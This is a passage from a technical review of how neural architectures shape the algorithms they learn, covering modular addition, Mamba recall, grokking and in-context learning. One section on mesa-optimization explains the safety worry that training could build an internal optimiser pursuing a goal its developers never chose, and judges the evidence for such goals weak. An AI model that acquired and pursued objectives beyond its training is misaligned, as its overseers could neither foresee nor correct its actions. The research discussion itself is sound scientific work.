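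Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a largely separate solution for each length. They also cite earlier studies in which transformers tracked states by parallel methods, similar to adding in pairs. But the sharing factor is a ratio of training-set sizes, and its low value may have another cause. To write the next partial sum, the transformer has to find the next number in the input. If every input has ten numbers, that number is always the same distance back. With mixed lengths, the distance varies, so finding the number requires arithmetic on positions that is not allowed in RASP-L. A transformer might therefore use the same method of adding at every length and still need extra data to learn to find the next number.

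The length generalization results agree with the sharing factors. With a label at each input, the dense state-space model was almost always perfect on sequences twice as long as the training sequences, while the transformer stayed close to chance in every format. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because it used learned position encodings, and those for positions beyond the training length were never trained.

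Recurrence alone is also not enough to make a network share much across lengths. Mamba, a state-space model, shared only slightly more than the transformer in two of the formats, and very little when it wrote the sums afterwards. Its update matrices are diagonal, so they rescale each component of the hidden state separately and cannot rotate it. A forecast that treated all recurrent networks alike would have missed this difference. The Mamba in these experiments also had six layers instead of one, which may also have contributed.

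### Recall in state-space models

There is better evidence about Mamba's mechanism on a different task, associative recall, in which the input lists pairs of keys and values and the network has to return the value for a given key. An induction head can do this. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compares how several architectures solve the task. Transformers and a state-space model called Based succeeded fully, both by induction. Two others, H3 and Hyena, failed, although they were among the best at recall in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so small differences between versions of the task evidently matter.

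Mamba came close to the transformers' accuracy using a different mechanism. Each of its layers contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and a state-space part with a longer memory. Mamba performed induction through the convolutions, a shortcut much like the altered keys that let one-layer transformers form induction heads. It used the same mechanism on a harder, tree-structured recall task, but without the convolutions it could learn that task by an induction mechanism similar to attention.

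This nearly fits the pattern that the preference claim predicts. Mamba's state-space part can learn the tree-structured task without the convolutions, so Mamba has at least two mechanisms available when they are present. It learns the one that uses the convolutions' built-in mixing of neighbours, and learns a different one when they are removed. However, nobody had scored the two mechanisms in advance to show that the one using the convolutions was easier.

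### Starting near the target mechanism

A more direct test of closeness is to keep the architecture and data fixed and start training nearer to a particular mechanism. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, did this with Mamba, which usually learns to copy strings much less well than a transformer does.

They first looked at what was missing. An eight-layer Mamba with one layer replaced by softmax attention learned to copy perfectly, and its attention head looked back to the right place in the original string. The layers of an ordinary Mamba tended to look only at recent tokens. The reason is visible in the coefficient that a state-space layer gives to token $j$ when it computes its output at position $i$:

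$$M_{ij}=C_i^\top\,\big(\bar A_i\,\bar A_{i-1}\cdots\bar A_{j+1}\big)\,\bar B_j$$

The vector $C_i$ acts like a query and $\bar B_j$ like a key. The matrices $\bar A$ between them control how quickly a token's contribution to the memory decays. If each one multiplies the memory by 0.9, 0.5% of the contribution remains after 50 steps. If each one is the identity, the coefficient is the product of a query and a key, as in linear attention.

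Trockman and colleagues therefore set the starting weights so that $\bar A$ was close to the identity. They also made the matrices that produce queries and keys similar to each other, so that related tokens would attend to each other from the start. Finally, they set the step size of the memory update to about 1 and made the short convolution pass its input through unchanged. They then trained the model as usual.

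With the new starting weights, a model with a memory of size 32 copied about as well as one with a memory of size 512 and the usual starting weights. The new weights also let a two-layer Mamba 2 fit strings of about 4,000 tokens, whereas it normally struggled with 1,000. The trained layer often had an attention pattern like that of the softmax layer it replaced.

These results favour distance from initialization over several other measures of closeness. As with the two sets of starting weights for parity, neither weight norm nor program length can explain the difference. But Trockman and colleagues chose the starting weights after seeing a network that could copy, so they didn't predict the mechanism from the architecture. The benefit may also come partly from longer memory rather than resemblance to attention. In tests of all sixteen combinations of the four changes, only the change to $\bar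 A$ had a significant effect on the original Mamba. In Mamba 2, the similar queries and keys also helped, and adding the neutral convolution brought many runs to 100% accuracy.

The trained layers didn't simply remain linear attention. Replacing the layer with actual linear attention gave worse results on longer strings, even when its keys and queries were much larger.

Mamba can also reach similar weights without this help, by training on a large body of text. After such training, some layers had almost no forgetting and had similar query and key matrices. When Trockman and colleagues started every layer of a new network with the weights of one such layer, the network learned to copy much more easily. A Mamba already trained on text also learned to copy about as well as one with the new starting weights. So a mechanism that is hard to reach from ordinary starting weights on a copying task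 may be easy to reach after training on varied data.

### Clock and Pizza

The architectures compared on state tracking and recall differ in many ways at once. Modular addition of two numbers lets researchers study smaller architectural changes, because they know in detail how its two main algorithms, Clock and Pizza, work. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle.

The Clock algorithm adds angles, as when a meeting that starts at 8 o'clock and lasts six hours ends at 2. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the angle of 2. A network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so adding two angles requires multiplication:

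$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) discovered the Pizza algorithm in a network whose attention was fixed to weight every token equally. The algorithm averages the points for the two numbers. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies inside the circle at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, or 60, which is again the angle of 2.

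Other pairs with the same sum also work. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 30 degrees, exactly opposite 210, and doubling it gives 60 too. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The candidate answers divide the circle into pairs of opposite slices, which explains the name. Identifying the line requires absolute values instead of products of the inputs, because

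$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$$

Two ReLU units are enough for each absolute value, as in the parity program.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. More generally, the algorithm is less certain when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. If $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

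$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad\qquad\text{Pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This difference makes it possible to tell which algorithm a network uses. In the network with fixed attention, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on $a-b$. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle from its embeddings, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. That circle alone gave 33% accuracy. Three circles with the numbers in different orders gave 91%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. An ordinary transformer with three circles was always correct, and its scores did not depend on $a-b$ in this way.

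*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap in this evidence. Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for every input, which confirmed that it doubles the angle but didn't explain how.

### Turning attention up and down

Attention multiplies quantities computed from its inputs, and ReLU layers compute absolute values. The architecture therefore suggests a forecast: strong attention should lead to Clock and weak attention to Pizza. Zhong and colleagues tested this by replacing the attention matrix $M$ with a mixture,

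$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha=1$ the network is an ordinary transformer, and at $\alpha=0$ it gives all tokens equal weight.

Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0 to 1. Low values mostly produced Pizza and high values mostly produced Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher $\alpha$ in wider networks. They suggest that width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention. That explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after seeing the result.

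This is one of the clearest tests of the preference claim. Both algorithms reach perfect accuracy, although their losses may differ. An ordinary transformer can also express Pizza's averaging step by learning to attend equally to both numbers, so limited expressiveness alone doesn't explain why it learns Clock. The researchers also changed the architecture gradually while keeping the task the same.

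However, the forecast covers only networks whose embeddings formed clear circles, which were about a third of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of those to future work. Someone who knew only $\alpha$ and the width could have made a good guess between Clock and Pizza if a network used one of them, but often it would have used neither.

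### Two algorithms or one?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder limits the number to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both groups.

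A prime number such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but neurons can do something similar. Suppose a neuron's response to the possible answers follows a wave with 17 cycles around the circle of 59 numbers. Two answers 7 apart get almost the same response, because $17\times7=119$, which is one more than twice 59, so the neuron is active for a group of answers spaced 7 apart. A wave with three cycles groups answers 20 apart. With enough different waves, only the correct answer gets a high response from all of them. McCracken and colleagues call the groups *approximate cosets* and prove that, for modulus $n$, a number of waves proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the others.

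They examined MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including the designs that produce Clock and Pizza, and found that this description fitted all of them. The number of waves grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli.

This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because the two groups describe the networks at different levels. McCracken and colleagues accept that quite different circuits can compute the waves. The prediction that a network will narrow down the answer with several waves could therefore be right for many architectures, so knowing the architecture would help little in making it. But a prediction of how the network computes each wave depends on the strength of attention.

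The architecture also affects how many waves the broader algorithm uses. If each input number has its own fixed input unit, an MLP with one hidden layer uses every possible wave, which is 29 for modulus 59. Adding a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings reduces this number considerably.

### Changes to speed and geometry

Some architectural changes affect when a network finds an algorithm more than which one it finds. Transformers often *grok* modular addition, meaning they fit the training examples early but solve new ones only much later. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) moved layer normalization to different places in a one-layer transformer and measured this delay for addition modulo 113.

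Normalizing only the MLP's input shortened the delay most. Normalizing the inputs to both the MLP and attention shortened it less, and normalizing only attention's input barely shortened it. All four versions ended with the wave-like embeddings that Clock and Pizza share. Singh and colleagues suggest that without normalization, the MLP can fit the training examples by relying on the length of its input vectors, a shortcut that doesn't help with new examples.

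In another version, Singh and colleagues normalized only the inputs to the queries and keys, and the network didn't solve new examples within 10,000 passes through the training data. They attribute this to attention becoming concentrated on fewer tokens, even though the sum depends on both numbers. That explanation fits the known algorithms, but their measure of wave-like structure doesn't distinguish Clock from Pizza, so the position of layer normalization could still affect which of them a network learns.

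Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, compared MLPs with transformers on three tasks that networks grok: modular addition, combining permutations, and the parity of three hidden bits among 40. For each answer, they treated the last-hidden-layer vectors of all inputs with that answer as a cloud of points. They measured how similar the clouds were in the positions of their centres and in the directions in which they spread.

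During training, the centres became more aligned and the directions of spread less aligned in MLPs, while the reverse happened in transformers. Chou and colleagues read these opposite changes as a sign that the two architectures learn in qualitatively different ways. The paper contradicts itself about whether more similar directions make the answers easier to separate, so it is hard to tell which changes help. In both architectures, the clouds also became smaller and lower-dimensional. Neither finding identifies an algorithm, and two networks could compute the same waves but arrange their last layers differently.

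### Searching for architectures that suit a task

Researchers can search for the architecture that makes a particular task easiest instead of comparing existing designs. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also replaced a transformer's nonlinear functions with adjustable curves, in the MLPs and in place of the attention softmax. They first trained several networks that shared the same curves, adjusting the weights on one part of the data and the curves on another. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, so any benefit had to come from the architecture and not from weights that had already learned the task.

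On eight small algorithmic tasks, including copying, modular addition and checking parentheses, the tuned networks often learned faster and depended less on the random seed. They learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times as fast. For copying, the researchers adjusted the weights on strings of up to 10 tokens and the curves on strings of up to 15. New networks with these curves copied strings of 16 to 20 tokens more accurately than before, but still made mistakes.

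Activation functions tuned for one algorithmic task rarely helped with others. The exceptions were mostly close relatives, such as addition with the digits in reverse order, and many of the tuned functions made other tasks harder than they were for a standard transformer. We would expect this if an architecture's defaults depend on its activation function, because a function that makes one algorithm easy may make another difficult.

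The results were different for language, where the best tuned networks changed next-token accuracy on a collection of children's stories by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on their size. Gains on computer code were somewhat larger relative to what the standard activation function already contributes. Activation functions tuned on one language or code dataset worked about equally well on the others. Nearly all the benefit came from the MLPs, since replacing the softmax in attention barely matched the standard design or did worse.

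Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers are closer to a local optimum for language than for algorithmic tasks. Predicting text probably requires many different computations, so no single curve can favour all of them. The networks tested were all tiny compared with current language models, and the differences could shrink in larger ones. Like most of the architecture comparisons, the search measured how quickly and how well networks learned. It shows that the architecture affects which tasks are easy, but a tuned network may learn the same algorithm as the standard transformer, only sooner.

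## Does the prediction hold in large language models?

Most of the networks in these experiments were small and trained on one narrow task. A large language model trains on text that mixes many tasks, and its developers don't arrange that text to teach it to learn from examples in a prompt. If gradient descent on the prompt is a default of transformers, it should still appear in such a model.

The boldest proposal of this kind, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), was that transformers have an architectural bias towards *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network itself runs an optimisation while it processes an input. The abstract of the revised version omits the architectural bias and makes the narrower claim that training on synthetic prediction tasks gives rise to such a process.

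The term *mesa-optimiser* comes from a paper by Hubinger and colleagues on the risks of learned optimisation. It means an optimisation procedure that training, the *base optimiser*, has built into the network. AI safety researchers worry about mesa-optimisers because their objective could differ from the one used in training, so a system might competently pursue a goal that its developers never chose. If some architectures made mesa-optimisers likely, developers would know to look for them.

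### Optimisers in small sequence models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence of vectors. In the simplest version, each sequence follows its own hidden rule:

$$s_{t+1}=W^*s_t+\text{noise}$$

As in the regression task, the rule is new and random every time. The prompt has no labelled examples, but each item serves as the label for the one before it. A good strategy is to estimate $W^*$ from neighbouring pairs by least squares and apply the estimate to the latest item.

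A gradient step in one attention layer needs an input and its answer in the same token, but here each token holds a single item. The theory therefore predicts that an early layer will copy each item into the next item's token, as the first half of an induction head does. After training, a linear probe on the first attention layer's output at position 50 could recover item 49 almost perfectly, but not items from much earlier. In another version, the network received only part of each state, so by von Oswald and colleagues' calculations it needed to combine several past observations. The probe could then recover items 46 to 49.

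They compared deeper networks with a relative of GD++ that transforms the inputs over several layers and then takes a single gradient step. Three results suggest that softmax transformers with MLPs and layer normalization do something similar:

- In later layers, probes recovered both the next item and the transformed inputs more accurately.
- Transformers with three and seven layers made nearly the same errors as three and seven steps of the algorithm, although the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy rather than resemblance.
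- From the second layer on, the researchers could replace a softmax attention layer with a linear one trained to imitate it. This hardly changed the loss if the items had enough dimensions.

The replacement experiment is evidence against a rival explanation, that the whole network works like an induction head. Such a network would find the most similar earlier items and average what followed them, which requires a sharply nonlinear softmax. But linear attention can implement several fast methods for least squares, so the experiment doesn't single out this algorithm. The matching errors don't single it out either, for the same reason as in the regression experiments.

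The trained networks could also do linear regression from a prompt, which they were not trained to do. As more examples were added, their error briefly rose before it fell, because the copying layer pairs every two adjacent items. In the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, it therefore also treats $x_2$ as the answer to $y_1$. Least squares applied to the same overlapping pairs produced a similar error curve. Language models can also get worse before they improve as examples are added, but this similarity is weak evidence that they use the same mechanism.

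Von Oswald and colleagues say that training led to an optimisation algorithm rather than the alternatives. They attribute this partly to the tasks, which least squares can solve, and partly to the architecture, since transformers can easily approximate least squares. Their experiments don't separate these two reasons. They also designed an attention layer that solves least squares in one step. *MesaNet* (2025) develops this layer for language models with up to a billion parameters, but because these models have a built-in solver, they can't show whether an ordinary transformer learns one.

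### Does this count as an optimiser?

For a linear model with slopes $w$, the gradients of the squared error (halved for convenience) and of the absolute error on one example are

$$(w^\top x-y)\,x\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{sign}(w^\top x-y)\,x$$

A layer whose weights implement one objective can't switch to another, because the objective is built into its arithmetic. The layer is still an optimiser on a broad definition, since it improves an internal model according to an objective. A stricter definition requires an optimiser to represent its objective separately, so that a different objective could replace it. The stricter definition is more useful for predicting dangerous behaviour, because without some such requirement, any program counts as an optimiser of whatever its outputs happen to maximise.

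The objective in these networks is also harmless. It measures how well a linear model fits the prompt, and the procedure does not evaluate the consequences of actions in the world. The experiments show that next-token training can produce an optimisation procedure that nobody programmed, but they provide little evidence that it will produce one with its own goals.

Prompts in natural language are also a different kind of problem. If a prompt gives a few French words with their translations, fitting those pairs cannot produce the translation of a new word. The model must have learned that translation in training, and the examples mainly indicate the task. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their explanation to the settings they studied and say that other settings need more work.

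### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

In 2023, Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that when pretrained GPT models learn from a prompt, they are doing implicit *fine-tuning*, or further training of the model on the same examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) points out that "gradient descent" has two meanings in this debate. In the regression experiments, it adjusts a small linear model that exists only for one prompt, whereas in the claim about fine-tuning, it adjusts the transformer's own weights, using gradients that pass through all its layers. Evidence for gradient descent in the regression experiments is therefore not evidence for the claim about fine-tuning.

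Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the algorithms a transformer can express from those a model pretrained on text has learned. The weight constructions concern only what a transformer can express. The regression experiments trained networks, but on prompts designed to teach in-context learning.

Shen and colleagues' main argument against gradient descent concerns the order of the examples. Standard gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order can't matter. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B, a language model released in 2023, eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning used SGD or Adam, which can depend on order.

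Deutch and colleagues reply that one can apply gradient descent to the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Each token in a language model can use only earlier tokens, so when several layers each take a gradient step, the later steps depend on the order of the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues note that stacking such layers gives a biased algorithm that differs from ordinary gradient descent. The order experiment therefore rules out standard gradient descent and counts against simple sequential versions, but other variants remain possible.

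Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens. The lists from prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The same was true when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, where they guessed an implicit model might be.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned copies with different learning rates or training times, most pairs also had little in common. So two runs of gradient descent can fail the test meant to distinguish gradient descent from prompting. The fine-tuning also ran for up to 200 passes over at most eight examples, whereas LLaMA-7B has only 32 layers in which to take steps.

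The difference in accuracy is more informative. With eight examples, fine-tuned models reached 42% on news classification and 36% to 49% on three other tasks. They needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, an accuracy comparable to that of prompted models given far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it learned about it in pretraining, as in the translation example.

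They also object that more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built construction's key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the coordinates in which a network represents its tokens would fill in those zeros without changing the computation, so the lack of zeros doesn't rule out the algorithm.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every part of the network that might hold an implicit model. They also say the hypothesis they tested, that the equivalence holds for every pretrained transformer and every task, may be too strong. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

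### The untrained-network control

Dai and colleagues had supported their claim with measurements taken inside the model. For one of these, they recorded the output of each attention layer at the last token in three conditions: without examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on those examples. They subtracted the first output from each of the others to get two changes, and the score is the cosine of the angle between those changes. It is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

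Deutch and colleagues found an error in how this score was calculated. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to the same length before subtracting. Suppose that the original output is $z$, and that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. If both are at right angles to $z$, each new output is twice as long as $z$, so the scaled changes are

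$$\frac{r-z}{2\|z\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r'-z}{2\|z\|}$$

Both contain $-z$, which gives a score of 0.25 even though the random vectors have nothing in common. Without the scaling, the average score over six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They then ran the comparison on a transformer with random weights. This network has not learned to use examples in a prompt, so any similarity must come from something else. The table shows the corrected scores for attention outputs and for a second measure, which compares changes in how strongly tokens attend to each other. The trained model has 1.3 billion parameters.

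| Dataset | Outputs: trained | Outputs: untrained | Attention: trained | Attention: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained network matched or beat the trained one on four of the five datasets, so this measure seems to detect something that transformers do regardless of their weights. This is plausibly because prompting and fine-tuning both pass the same examples through the same matrices, so the changes they produce are built from some of the same vectors.

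Deutch and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones holds only for the first measure. On the second, the trained model scored higher on three datasets, by a wide margin on SST5. Training may have added some resemblance to fine-tuning there, though even the highest of these scores is far from 1.

This control matters most when predicting algorithms from architecture, because the untrained network has the same architecture. If a supposed sign of an algorithm is present before training, finding it afterwards can't show that training produced the algorithm.

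Other measures have the same problem. Researchers often use *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal vectors into many features, and then automatically score how well each feature can be explained in words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores were often similar for trained and random networks, and recommends random networks as a routine baseline.

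Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can depend only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers after it. They therefore tested a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. The average score rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention. Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the new version's larger updates caused the improvement.

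### Context as a change of weights

More recent work appears to revive the idea of implicit fine-tuning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is the same as that of a particular change to the block's MLP weights. Let $a$ be the attention output for a token without the context, $a_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. Ignoring residual connections, the change is

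$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa_C$$

As an example with single numbers, suppose $W=3$ and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 4. The MLP then receives $3\times4=12$. Without the context, a weight of 6 would produce the same input, because $6\times2=12$.

Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. Any sequence of changes, even a random one, can be written this way, because for each change $G$ one can define a loss that falls fastest in the direction of $G$, and the loss can be different at every step. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows from algebra. They say the substance of the result is that each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

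The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and also when a recurrent layer replaces attention. It therefore can't show that training has produced a learning algorithm. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the sequence, to later blocks and to layer normalization. This makes the result more realistic, but it still isn't specific to trained networks.

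The experiments by Dherin and colleagues are better evidence because they could have come out differently. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit weight changes reduced the error much as actual fine-tuning of the MLP did, and the two kinds of change pointed in similar directions. This supports a link with gradient descent, but on the task where the evidence for one was already strongest. An untrained network would be a useful control here too.

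They also report that as the prompt grows, the implicit changes shrink steadily if the block uses attention but remain unstable if it uses a recurrent layer. They think this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. However, softmax attention computes an average, and adding one item usually changes an average of many items less than an average of a few. Some of the stability may therefore be present before training.

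Unlike fine-tuning, which produces one set of weights for all queries, the exact implicit change is different for each query token. Dherin and colleagues could approximate these changes with a single fixed change in a one-layer transformer trained on regression.

### Limits that survive pretraining

The evidence from large models is stronger for predictions about which tasks are hard for transformers. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested whether the limits derived from C-RASP still matter after pretraining on huge amounts of text. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters had to copy strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, or find the neighbour of a given token in them. The study also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200.

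| Task | C-RASP program? | Large models, prompted | GPT-2, fine-tuned, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the neighbour of a token that occurs once | Yes | Good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a token's first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a token's last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy dropped |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
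| Copy a string with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy dropped |

The prompted models did not follow the theory's ranking. They copied repeated tokens well, although no program for this exists, and often failed to find a token's first neighbour, although a program does exist. These strings were short, and the theory concerns generalization to longer ones, so the results don't contradict it. But guesses based on the theory about what a pretrained model does well would often have been wrong.

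The theory predicts no difference between left and right, so the observed difference is especially informative. In the sequence 3, 7, 4, 9, 7, an induction head finds the 4 to the right of the first 7, while an *anti-induction head* finds the 3 to its left by attending to the first 7 and copying what the previous-token head wrote there. Both circuits need two heads, including the same previous-token head, so the architecture gives no obvious reason to prefer either.

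Pretrained models nevertheless copied better to the right than to the left in every comparison. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled induction heads, forward copying got much worse, and disabling anti-induction heads had the same effect on backward copying. They suggest that pretraining produces more and stronger induction heads because predicting text more often requires the token that came next than the one that came before. They did not analyse the training text, but if they are right, the training data favoured one of two circuits that the architecture makes about equally easy to learn.

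Fine-tuning GPT-2 on each task strengthened the heads that the task needed and largely removed the difference between directions, but the limits remained. The fine-tuned model generalized perfectly to longer strings on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program (treating left and right, and forwards and backwards, as separate tasks), but not on the four that lack one. This supports the claim about limits and extends the successful predictions about length generalization to a pretrained model, but it provides no evidence about whether language models run gradient descent.

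The limits also appeared in ordinary prompting once the text was long enough. Veitsman and colleagues asked the large models to copy paragraphs of meaningless Latin-like text, each about 500 tokens long. In the copies that were close to the right length, errors almost always began after a token that had more than one possible successor in the paragraph, which is the case where an induction head is not enough.

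The fine-tuning results come from a single model, and the prompted models date from 2024. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether limits on length generalization will matter for larger models trained on very long contexts, because few real inputs may be longer than the training inputs.
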